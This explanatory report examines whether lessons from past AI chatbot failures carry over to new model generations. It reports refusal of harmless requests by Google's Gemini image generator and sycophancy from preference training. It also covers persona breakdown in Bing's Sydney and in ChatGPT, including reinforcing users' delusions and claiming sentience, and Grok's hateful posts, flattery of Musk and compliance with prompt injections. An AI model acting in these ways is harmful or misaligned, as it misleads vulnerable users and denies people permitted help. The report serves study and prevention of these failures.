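Developers can also create the same pressure without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge reward a small model using rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with rubrics that played down those values. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. When they picked values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Still, a developer who stopped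 using thumbs ratings could reintroduce the problem through a rubric that asks for kindness.

Preference training may affect which questions a model gives in on more than how often it gives in. Huang and Cai measured how far each model yielded to pressure on each of 240 questions, and found that most of the final pattern across questions formed during post-training. They tried to predict this pattern for Tülu 3 8B from other models' behaviour under pressure, after accounting for how each model behaved without pressure. Tülu's own checkpoint from the preference stage removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with only 19% for a different model trained from the same base. Two models can therefore have similar average scores but give in on different questions.

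### Which causes a new generation inherits

Some causes of sycophancy persist when the model changes because they come from the data or the product, while others depend on choices the developer makes again for each model.

| Cause | What happens in a new generation |
|---|---|
| Deference to claims in the prompt | Probably returns with any new pretraining |
| Assistant-style data and example answers | Carry the tendency over if the developer reuses them |
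| Reward signals and rubrics | Carry it over if reused, but the developer can drop or rebalance them |
| User profiles and memory | Stay in the product whichever model runs in it |
| The particular questions on which a model gives in | Mostly change with new post-training |

Yao and colleagues found deference in base models from several developers, which makes it the hardest of these to remove. Its strength varies, and post-training can adjust it, but developers can expect to deal with it again in every generation of models.

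Sycophancy passed on through reused data is easier to avoid. A developer can screen its example answers for flattery before training on them, as OpenAI later filtered its data for mentions of goblins. Yang and colleagues recommend addressing sycophancy at every stage, starting with the pretraining data, because most of the behaviour is already present before preference training begins.

Product features such as memory can add sycophancy to a model that has little of its own. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality had a similar effect, even when the conversation was a different person's, while long passages of neutral text slightly reduced agreement. Replacing the model doesn't remove this cause, so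 a developer needs to test each new model with memory switched on.

The list of questions that drew sycophantic answers from the old model is the part of the lesson most likely to go out of date. Huang and Cai found that for models trained on example answers, even sharing a base model did little to predict where the finished models would be sycophantic. Some models that skipped that stage and learned from rewards alone were exceptions. All of the models were open, so commercial ones may behave differently. If the result holds, old prompts are most useful for checking an update that keeps most of the earlier post-training. A new generation of OpenAI's model could answer honestly about the soggy cereal cafe and still flatter someone with a different bad idea.

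## Do lessons about persona breakdown carry over to later chatbots?

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI technology to its search engine, Bing. Many users came to know it by Microsoft's internal name, Sydney. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* reports that the chatbot angrily ended chats after users questioned its answers, claimed to be sentient, and once wrote as if in an existential crisis, pleading for help. This is persona breakdown, in which a model shifts from its intended assistant character to one that is hostile, is unstable or encourages users' delusions.

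### Sydney and the turn limit

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the Bing chatbot's first week, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or let users provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". The company thought long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering. It also said the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's questions, a cause that Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* found more interesting. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft didn't "entirely envision" that people would use the chatbot for social entertainment, so its testers may have had little reason to try such long chats.

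That same week, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic. AI Business' *Microsoft Curbs Bing AI Chatbot After Weird Behavior* quotes the reason for clearing the earlier conversation, "so the model won't get confused". Microsoft expected the cap to bother few people, because most found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

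Users objected anyway, as Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports, and Microsoft began to relax the cap the following week. Digital Trends and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* give the later figures:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 5 | 50 |
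| Late February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

By June, Microsoft allowed sessions twice as long as the ones it had blamed for Bing Chat's persona breakdown in February. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* explains that the company had since changed the software, partly by adding tags that helped the model keep track of who had said what. The low cap was a model-specific lesson that stopped applying within four months. But Microsoft was also under pressure to raise the cap, so the higher limits don't prove that the model had become stable.

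Tagging the speakers addresses confusion about who said what, but it doesn't obviously stop a model from copying its user's tone. The broader lesson from Sydney is that a long conversation can pull a chatbot away from its intended character. That lesson could still apply to chatbots that have no cap on conversation length and don't confuse the speakers.

### Long conversations with ChatGPT

On 26 August 2025, two and a half years after Sydney, OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in ChatGPT. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025) connects the statement with a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April after extensive conversations with ChatGPT.

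OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that the company's safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, when someone first mentions suicide, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline, but after many messages it might eventually give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time" but didn't say when.

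Sydney had become hostile, while ChatGPT later became too accommodating. A developer that had learned from Sydney only to test new models for rudeness would have missed this problem.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) documents 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and the users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. Nearly all the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations, but this doesn't show that length caused them. According to Stanford's summary of the research, after a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average, so the romance may have kept people talking.

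OpenAI already encouraged users to take a break during very long sessions, a much gentler measure than Microsoft's cap. A week after its August statement, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later claimed an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. But in May 2026 the company was still adding protections for cases where "risk emerges over time" (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*).

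### GPT-4o and GPT-5 over twenty turns

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, independently checked whether GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o. They tested both models in ChatGPT itself as well as through the API, since most researchers use only the API. They ran 14 opening messages, on topics such as conspiracies, manic experiences and odd theories, with each model in each setting, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusions. Research assistants copied every message across by hand for the ChatGPT conversations.

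Two assistants then graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and could mark several instances in one reply. The table shows the average totals per turn.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 in ChatGPT | GPT-4o through the API | GPT-5 through the API |
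|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the drama | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| All protective behaviours | 2.39 | 3.22 | 0.29 | 5.05 |

In ChatGPT, GPT-5's score for harmful behaviour was less than a third of GPT-4o's. The two models reinforced delusions and escalated the drama at similar rates in the first few turns, but their rates differed sharply in the second half of the conversations. They suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. GPT-4o's pattern is close to OpenAI's hotline example. One assistant noted that GPT-4o had recommended professional help early on and then, around turn seven, "started to escalate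 rapidly". The change came too late for a five-turn test to detect, and Microsoft's original five-turn cap would have ended the conversation before it happened.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that one model name gave opposite results within two months. Like chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever version is in ChatGPT at the time. A mid-August 2025 test on Spiral-Bench, the automated benchmark that supplied the audit's opening messages, recorded about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues used the same openings and the same AI grader and found more protective behaviour than harmful. The results for chatgpt-4o-latest hardly changed between the two dates, so differences in method probably don't explain the reversal. OpenAI had most likely changed the version that gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to.

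If someone had tested GPT-5 in August and concluded that it feeds delusions, that lesson would have been outdated by October, even though the version number hadn't changed. A finding that a model doesn't feed delusions could become outdated in the same way.

The audit is small, and the human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the overall harmful and protective scores). Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT's memory, which they suspect makes delusions worse. The audit's twenty-turn conversations are also far shorter than many real ones.

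### Do other developers' models have the same weakness?

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead of simulated users in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and had older and newer models write the chatbot's next reply in each. An AI judge then checked the replies for 16 behaviours linked to delusions and found some of them in every model.

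Among OpenAI's models, the rate of the delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a user's delusion, rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. It was 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. Among the Claude models, Opus 4.7 was more prone than the smaller Haiku 4.5 to behaviours such as romantic attachment (27.0% against 13.6%). Moore and colleagues chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

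They also tested the effect of length directly by adding earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Adding 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for delusional behaviour in the earlier chatbot replies. GPT-5.4 showed far less delusional behaviour than GPT-4o, but it also got worse with more earlier messages.

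Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The messages came from an imaginary user who was isolated and sleep-deprived and gradually became psychotic. Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat the user's experiences as a possible mental health problem. The researchers also counted how often each model advised the user to spend less time with the chatbot.

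| Model | First treated it as a health problem | Days with advice to step away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Never | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised the crisis, but the next version, Sonnet 4.5, recognised it within a week. The older Claude Haiku 3.5 had recognised it on day 22, so Sonnet 4 did worse than an earlier model from the same company. Sterna and colleagues think Haiku 4.5 overreacted by treating mild symptoms as an illness and sending the user elsewhere. They ran only one conversation per model, so the day of recognition could differ in a second run.

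Chatbots don't always drift in long conversations. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) studied how conversation length affects a model's replies to a delusional user. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026), Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini often reinforced the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude were safer. 404 Media identifies the Claude model as Opus 4.5, and PC Gamer reports that the researchers found its safety interventions "remarkably consistent" as the conversation grew.

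Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *ContextEcho*, using a real coding session of 1,242 turns in which nobody was in distress. They copied the conversation at 12 points, gave each copy to a model and asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A Claude model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they fitted the usual assistant character.

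After the coding session, 17 of 23 models from ten organisations had drifted from that character by at least 0.3 points compared with the control. In a later round, Anthropic's Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly drifted. The change was usually mild. For example, a model that normally said it had no preferences might say it preferred Python, rather than plead for help. Ding and colleagues also used other AI judges on a larger set of sessions. The judges agreed on which models drifted more, but some found drift in the opposite direction on average, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

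### What pulls a model out of character

The control in *ContextEcho* suggests that length alone doesn't cause the drift, because the filler was as long as the real session. Drift was also present at the first point tested in each session, and it declined slightly afterwards.

Earlier researchers had suspected that personas break down because conversations get long. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which copies of Llama 2 talked to each other and drifted from their assigned personalities within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that they suggested attention decay as the explanation, meaning that as a conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of what the model is processing and has less influence on the next reply.

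Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have looked for the cause inside the models. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Researchers can use them to see whether further training has shifted a model's character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the idea from single traits to whole characters. They measured how far a model was from its assistant character as follows:

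1. They told the model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activity while it answered questions.
2. They recorded the same activity while it answered as its normal self.
3. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the normal assistant. The result is a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis.
4. They measured how far the model's activity lay along that direction at each turn of a conversation.

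They did this for Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, and then had other AI models hold conversations of up to 15 turns with them. All three stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

In one conversation, the user came to believe they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." By then its activity was far from the assistant end of the axis. Models gave more harmful answers on average when they were further from that end, but distance doesn't always mean harm, since the model could be playing either an angel or a demon.

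Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but hardly predicted how much that position would change from the previous turn. A model's position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written and much less on where the model was before. Emotional confessions and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away from its usual persona, while practical questions brought it back. Microsoft observed that Bing copied its users' tone, and these results fit that observation better than the idea that long sessions confused it. Long conversations may be riskier mainly because they give people more time to reach such subjects.

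*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) puts more weight on the history of the conversation. In the delusional conversations it analyzed, chatbots spread false beliefs mostly by staying consistent with their earlier replies. The two results may be compatible, because Lu and colleagues measured a model's internal state, while *The Dynamics of Delusion* studied how delusional content persists. But they suggest different fixes. If a chatbot is repeating its own mistakes, clearing the conversation, as Microsoft did after every fifth turn, should help. If the user's latest message is the main cause, a distressed user can produce the same drift again in a new chat.

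Lu and colleagues also tried a fix inside the model, called activation capping. It stops the model's position on the axis from falling below a floor:

h ← h − v × min(p − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity, v is the direction of the axis (with length 1), p is the current position and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5, the formula moves a model at 3 up by 2 and leaves a model at 6 unchanged. On prompts that used role-play to get harmful answers, capping cut the rate of such answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama with no loss of ability. It also stopped Qwen from encouraging the user who had the theory about a new mind.

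These results are the best reason to expect the lesson to transfer. The 275 roles fell in almost the same order along the main dimension in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The axis also had similar effects in base models, before post-training, where it favoured helpful human characters such as consultants. Pretraining seems to make many characters available, and post-training seems to select one of them. If so, new pretraining will bring the other characters back, and the developer will have to secure the assistant character again each time. All three models were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so the largest commercial models may differ.

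### Is the Sydney lesson forgotten, neglected or obsolete?

The three questions about an old lesson have different answers for different versions of the Sydney lesson.

| Version of the lesson | Still fails without the fix? | Held? | Acted on? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit Bing to five turns | Apparently not, after the software changes | Yes | Yes | Obsolete for Bing by June 2023 |
| Test chatbots in long conversations | Yes, short tests still miss failures | Yes, at OpenAI by 2025 | Late | Still valid; probably neglected for a time |
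| Long conversations can pull a chatbot out of character | Yes, in most models tested | Yes, at OpenAI by 2025 | Partly | Still valid; fixes incomplete |

The conclusion about the cap is the least certain, because nobody outside Microsoft could compare Bing with and without the software changes. Microsoft might also have removed the cap even if it was still preventing breakdowns. Few people today would accept a chatbot that stops after five questions, and a coding agent could hardly work under such a limit. Memory would also make a cap less effective by carrying details from one session into the next.

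There is stronger evidence that the broader lesson is still valid. Lu and colleagues came close to testing models without the fix. They ran three models without capping, and all three drifted. A commercial model includes its developer's fixes, so a good result from one doesn't show that the lesson is obsolete.

OpenAI probably knew of the problem well before its August 2025 statement, since Bing's chatbot used its technology and Microsoft had published its diagnosis. But OpenAI didn't add tests with a long simulated conversation to its safety reports until March 2026, three years after Sydney. That looks more like neglect than forgetting, though only internal records could show whether the people who launched GPT-4o had the lesson in mind.

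The later research also suggests changing the lesson from "Long sessions confuse the model" to "Emotional or self-reflective conversations pull the model out of character, and long conversations are more likely to reach those subjects." The new wording leads a developer to test those subjects from the first turn, and again after hundreds of messages, instead of counting turns.

A future model could still make even this version of the lesson obsolete. GPT-6's result in *ContextEcho* is the best sign of that so far, but it comes from questions asked after coding sessions. Moore and colleagues ran tests with the histories of people who came to harm, but the newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.4.

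## Do lessons about misbehaviour caused by system prompts carry over?

A developer can change a system prompt in minutes, and the change affects every conversation that follows. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, misbehaved in public three times in the first seven months of 2025 after its instructions changed. The model was Grok 3 each time, so these incidents help show whether xAI learned from a failure while the model stayed the same.

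| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | xAI's explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee made the change without asking anyone | Remove the line |
| 14 May | Give a specific answer on a political topic | Someone got around the review process | Publish the prompts, add checks, monitor answers around the clock |
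| 7–8 July | Be blunt and engaging, and match the tone of the post | A software update added retired instructions | Delete them, rebuild the system, test more before release |

### Three incidents on Grok 3

Users found the February instruction because xAI let them read Grok's system prompt. As Fortune (2025) reports, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. Grok 3 had come out the week before.

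In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on X, even when users asked about baseball statistics. xAI said a change to Grok's prompt had broken its policies. It didn't disclose the wording, but Informed Comment (2025), a politics blog, reports that independent researchers got similar replies by adding an instruction to treat claims of white genocide as true. The model was almost certainly Grok 3, because a copy of Grok's prompt posted on 27 April gives that name (phrawzty, 2025, *Grok (x.ai) prompt*) and xAI didn't release Grok 4 until 9 July.

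Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI would respond by publishing its system prompts on GitHub, making it harder for employees to change them without a review, and setting up a team to catch bad answers that its automated systems had missed. According to IT-Online, the company also promised that the public could comment on "every prompt change".

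The July incident began with an authorised change. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". It also told Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update added a second set of instructions. Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, some unprompted. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X after 16 hours.

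Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's diagnosis at length. The company ran ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part matters. It blamed three lines from the second set:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering
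- it should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its values and to echo any hate speech already in the thread. Musk, with a different emphasis, called the bot "too compliant to user prompts".

Willison had first suspected the lines from the 4 July weekend, which were in the published prompt. xAI blamed other lines, which were not in that prompt. xAI was in a much better position to run the experiment, but it also had a reason to prefer blaming an accident over a deliberate edit. Outsiders could once have tested each line on Grok 3, but by September 2026 researchers had lost access to the model.

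### What a recurrence on the same model rules out

Grok 3 is the counterpart of the older airliner in Benkard's study. If a failure returns while the model stays the same, a new model can't have made the lesson obsolete. In Benkard's terms, the carry-over rate θ is 1, so the organisation must have forgotten the lesson, neglected it or chosen too weak a remedy.

One weakness of this argument is that xAI may have retrained Grok 3 under the same name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", and he may have been referring to more than prompt changes. But xAI wrote that the cause of the July failure was independent of the underlying language model. If that is right, it doesn't matter much whether Grok 3 received extra training.

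The incidents also differ from one another. In February an employee changed the prompt without asking anyone for approval. In May xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it was inadequate, and somebody got around it.

The July failure happened despite the May remedies. The instructions reached Grok through a change in the surrounding software, which a rule about who may edit the prompt file might not have covered. xAI's engineers had stopped using those instructions, but an old piece of code could still add them to the prompt.

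Publishing prompts didn't help either, because the lines xAI blamed were missing from its published prompt history. The technology writer Gruber (2025) pointed out that publishing prompt changes had been xAI's main argument for trusting it after May, and wrote, "Turns out they don't publish all of them." Willison thought xAI should publish each prompt automatically when it went live, since the manual process clearly wasn't working. This looks like neglect, because xAI had stated the lesson publicly less than two months earlier and acted on only part of it.

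A more useful version of the lesson would be to review and test everything the model receives, whether a person or a program supplied it. That would have covered all three incidents.

### Old wording and new faults on Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 the day after it switched off Grok's replies. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company had removed the permission to make politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts. Grok 4's prompt still had it. In mid-July, MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the line there with the condition that such claims be "well substantiated".

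Keeping the line may have been reasonable. If xAI's ablations were right, other instructions had caused the July posts. But those experiments explained a failure on Grok 3, and the same wording could have had a different effect on Grok 4. xAI had released no system card, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tested the line on the new model.

It is hard to judge the system prompt line from what happened next, because Grok 4 also produced "MechaHitler", but for a different reason. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a meme about the old model's incident.

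Grok 4 also had a fault that no instruction in its system prompt explained. When Willison asked it to choose a side between Israel and Palestine in one word, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison's best guess was that Grok took Musk's views as a guide because it "knows" that it comes from xAI and that Musk owns xAI. A developer that had learned from the spring incidents only to look for bad lines in the prompt would have found none.

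xAI responded with more lines in the prompt. They required Grok to reach its own conclusions, whatever Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said, and to avoid searching the web for its own identity. The company acknowledged that this wasn't enough and said that a fix to the model itself was on the way.

In November 2025 Grok started to praise Musk extravagantly on X, for example by ranking him above the basketball player LeBron James for fitness. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found that the published prompt had changed three days earlier and included an instruction not to base answers on Musk's beliefs, but nothing in the prompt clearly explained the praise. When the reporter asked Grok's private chatbot the question about James, its answer favoured James, so the fault seemed limited to the version on X.

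By then xAI had a newer model, Grok 4.1. VentureBeat reports that Grok was often much more critical when users replaced Musk with Bill Gates or somebody else in the same prompts. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" (users setting out to get flattering answers), according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. That may explain some of the answers, but not why the same wording drew more praise for Musk than for Gates.

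The instruction against relying on Musk's beliefs may even have worked as written. Stopping a model from copying a person's opinions doesn't necessarily stop it from praising him.

### Why the same instruction can have different effects

A model receives its system prompt as text, along with the conversation. Its training affects how it interprets a phrase in the prompt, such as "politically incorrect", and how much weight it gives that phrase relative to what the user has written. If the training changes, the same phrase can lead to different answers.

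*The New York Times* tested the effect of the wording by giving Grok the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Reporters sent 41 political questions through the API with each prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose with the 16 May prompt but named the left with the 6 July prompt.

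FlowingData (2025) quotes the finding that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions but to the left on about a third, mostly ones about social issues. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so the leftward shifts were the opposite of what he wanted. A version for businesses without xAI's editorial instructions was much more neutral on the same questions. The wording of the instructions clearly affected Grok's answers, but xAI could not use it to steer every subject.

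A better way to isolate the model's effect is to give different models the same instruction. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) did this with the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales. The researchers assigned each model a political role from each of the four quadrants and had it take the test 100 times per role. GPT-4's answers matched the role in all four cases, while GPT-3.5 followed the roles less reliably. Without a role, both models landed in the libertarian left quadrant, so a developer who compared only their default answers wouldn't have expected this difference.

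On 12 July 2025, in a post that Maginative reproduces, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt. He concluded that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" and hoped the next model would be better.

Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt update for the July posts at all, because a small edit wouldn't push other companies' models into Nazism. That is probably too strong as a general claim, but it points to a second lesson. Besides better control of its prompts, xAI needed a model that a bad prompt couldn't push so far. The lesson about prompt control can carry over to Grok 4 unchanged, but resistance to bad prompts has to be checked again on each new model.

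### Who may change the prompt

Lessons about how prompt changes are approved should stay valid longer than lessons about how prompts are worded. A rule that two people must approve every change takes effect before any model receives the prompt, so it works the same way for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and it would work for a model from another company.

Approval does little to prevent a change that the person in charge wants, though. After Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his, as WBUR (2025) reports. No employee had to bypass a review to make that change. The permission to be politically incorrect was also official. The Decoder reports that xAI rolled back the prompt after the antisemitic posts and restored the permission on 15 July.

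A developer needs to control who can edit a prompt and to test what each edit does. After the July incident, xAI said it had simulated the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's misbehaviour, to confirm that the fault was gone, and had added checks before release. Replaying old incidents is worth doing for every model, because a pass on Grok 3 is little evidence that Grok 4 would also pass.

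People outside a company may be able to detect some system prompt edits that it doesn't publish. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested a method for auditing models for ideological bias, using Grok 4's published system prompt and a copy that the researchers had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on long, real prompts as well as short invented ones. However, the study included only one edited version of the Grok prompt, and a subtler edit might be much harder to detect.

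### Google's images of people

Google had a related failure in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini app started creating pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) acknowledged for the company that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". Google had already turned the feature off.

The problems with Gemini's image generator had two causes. Google had tuned it to show a wide range of people so that one ethnicity wouldn't dominate. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the company as saying this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". A variety of faces makes sense in pictures of doctors, but it can be wrong in a historical scene. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

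"Tuning" can mean training as well as written instructions, and Google's explanation doesn't give any wording, so this case is only partly comparable to Grok's. But both companies made a correction with certain requests in mind and applied it to many others. The text about South Africa turned up in answers about baseball in May 2025 for much the same reason. Both failures could have happened with an ordinary model. Developers can learn from both to test new instructions on requests unrelated to their purpose, and that lesson applies whichever model is in use.

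xAI had Grok posting again within days, while Google planned to keep Gemini from generating pictures of people until it had made significant improvements, according to Android Authority. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reports that Google withdrew the feature for internal testing and warned that Gemini might still produce inaccurate images.

It's unclear whether a similar fault returned. Anyone can ask a later Gemini model for a historical scene, but outsiders can't remove Google's fixes, so they couldn't tell from an accurate picture whether the original lesson is still needed.

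### Grok in 2026

Grok's political answers changed again between models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July with the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 shifted its position towards both liberal and conservative users. Grok 4.3 shifted only towards conservative users, and it answered them more often than Grok 3 had. The average did not show this change when the researcher counted refusals as neutral answers. The audit can't show whether xAI intended the change or caused it accidentally through another training decision.

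In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and called for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok was repeating inflammatory text from user profiles. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the developer or the user. This can happen without anyone at xAI editing the system prompt, so a review of prompt changes would not have stopped it.

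xAI had plenty of warning about this type of failure. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described several such weaknesses in Grok. He had reported them to xAI and answered its questions for weeks, but the company closed every report as "Informational". Two months later, when Grok 3 was new, Willison called X one of the most hostile settings he could imagine for prompt injection, because Grok seemed to search posts for every reply. One user had already shown that a post containing a made-up word and a hidden instruction could make Grok answer anyone who used that word with a haiku.

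The July 2025 failure also involved text from X users, since xAI said its update had made Grok "susceptible" to their posts. The models changed between 2024 and 2026, but Grok kept reading what strangers wrote, so the lesson that such text can control a reply has stayed valid. xAI neglected this problem early on, though it may later have added defences that failed in August.

The product's name has also become a less reliable indication of which model it uses. In October 2026 Musk said that Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, along with the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). An instruction that xAI wrote for Grok may not have the same effect on Claude, so xAI would have to test it again, but it could keep the same rule about who has to approve changes to the system prompt.

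## What happens when fixes made for an old model are kept on a new one?

A company that switches its product to a new model usually keeps the system prompt, including every line added to correct a fault. It is a mistake to drop lines that are still needed or to keep lines that no longer are. Keeping an unneeded line is sometimes harmful, because the new model may respond to it quite differently than the old one did.

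### How a fix becomes a fault

A new model may already do what its predecessor had to be told to do, and it may also follow instructions more closely. Either change can cause a forceful instruction written for the old model to make the new one do too much. Suppose a good answer takes about eight web searches. The old model does three on its own, and an instruction to be thorough adds five. The new model does seven on its own and follows instructions more closely, so the same instruction adds ten, for a total of 17.

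When GPT-5 came out in 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* warned that instructions typical for other models, such as "Be THOROUGH when gathering information", might make GPT-5 overdo what it would have done anyway. According to The Decoder, the makers of the code editor Cursor found that their old prompts about thoroughness made GPT-5 call too many tools (programs that a model can run, such as a search), and toning the prompts down helped.

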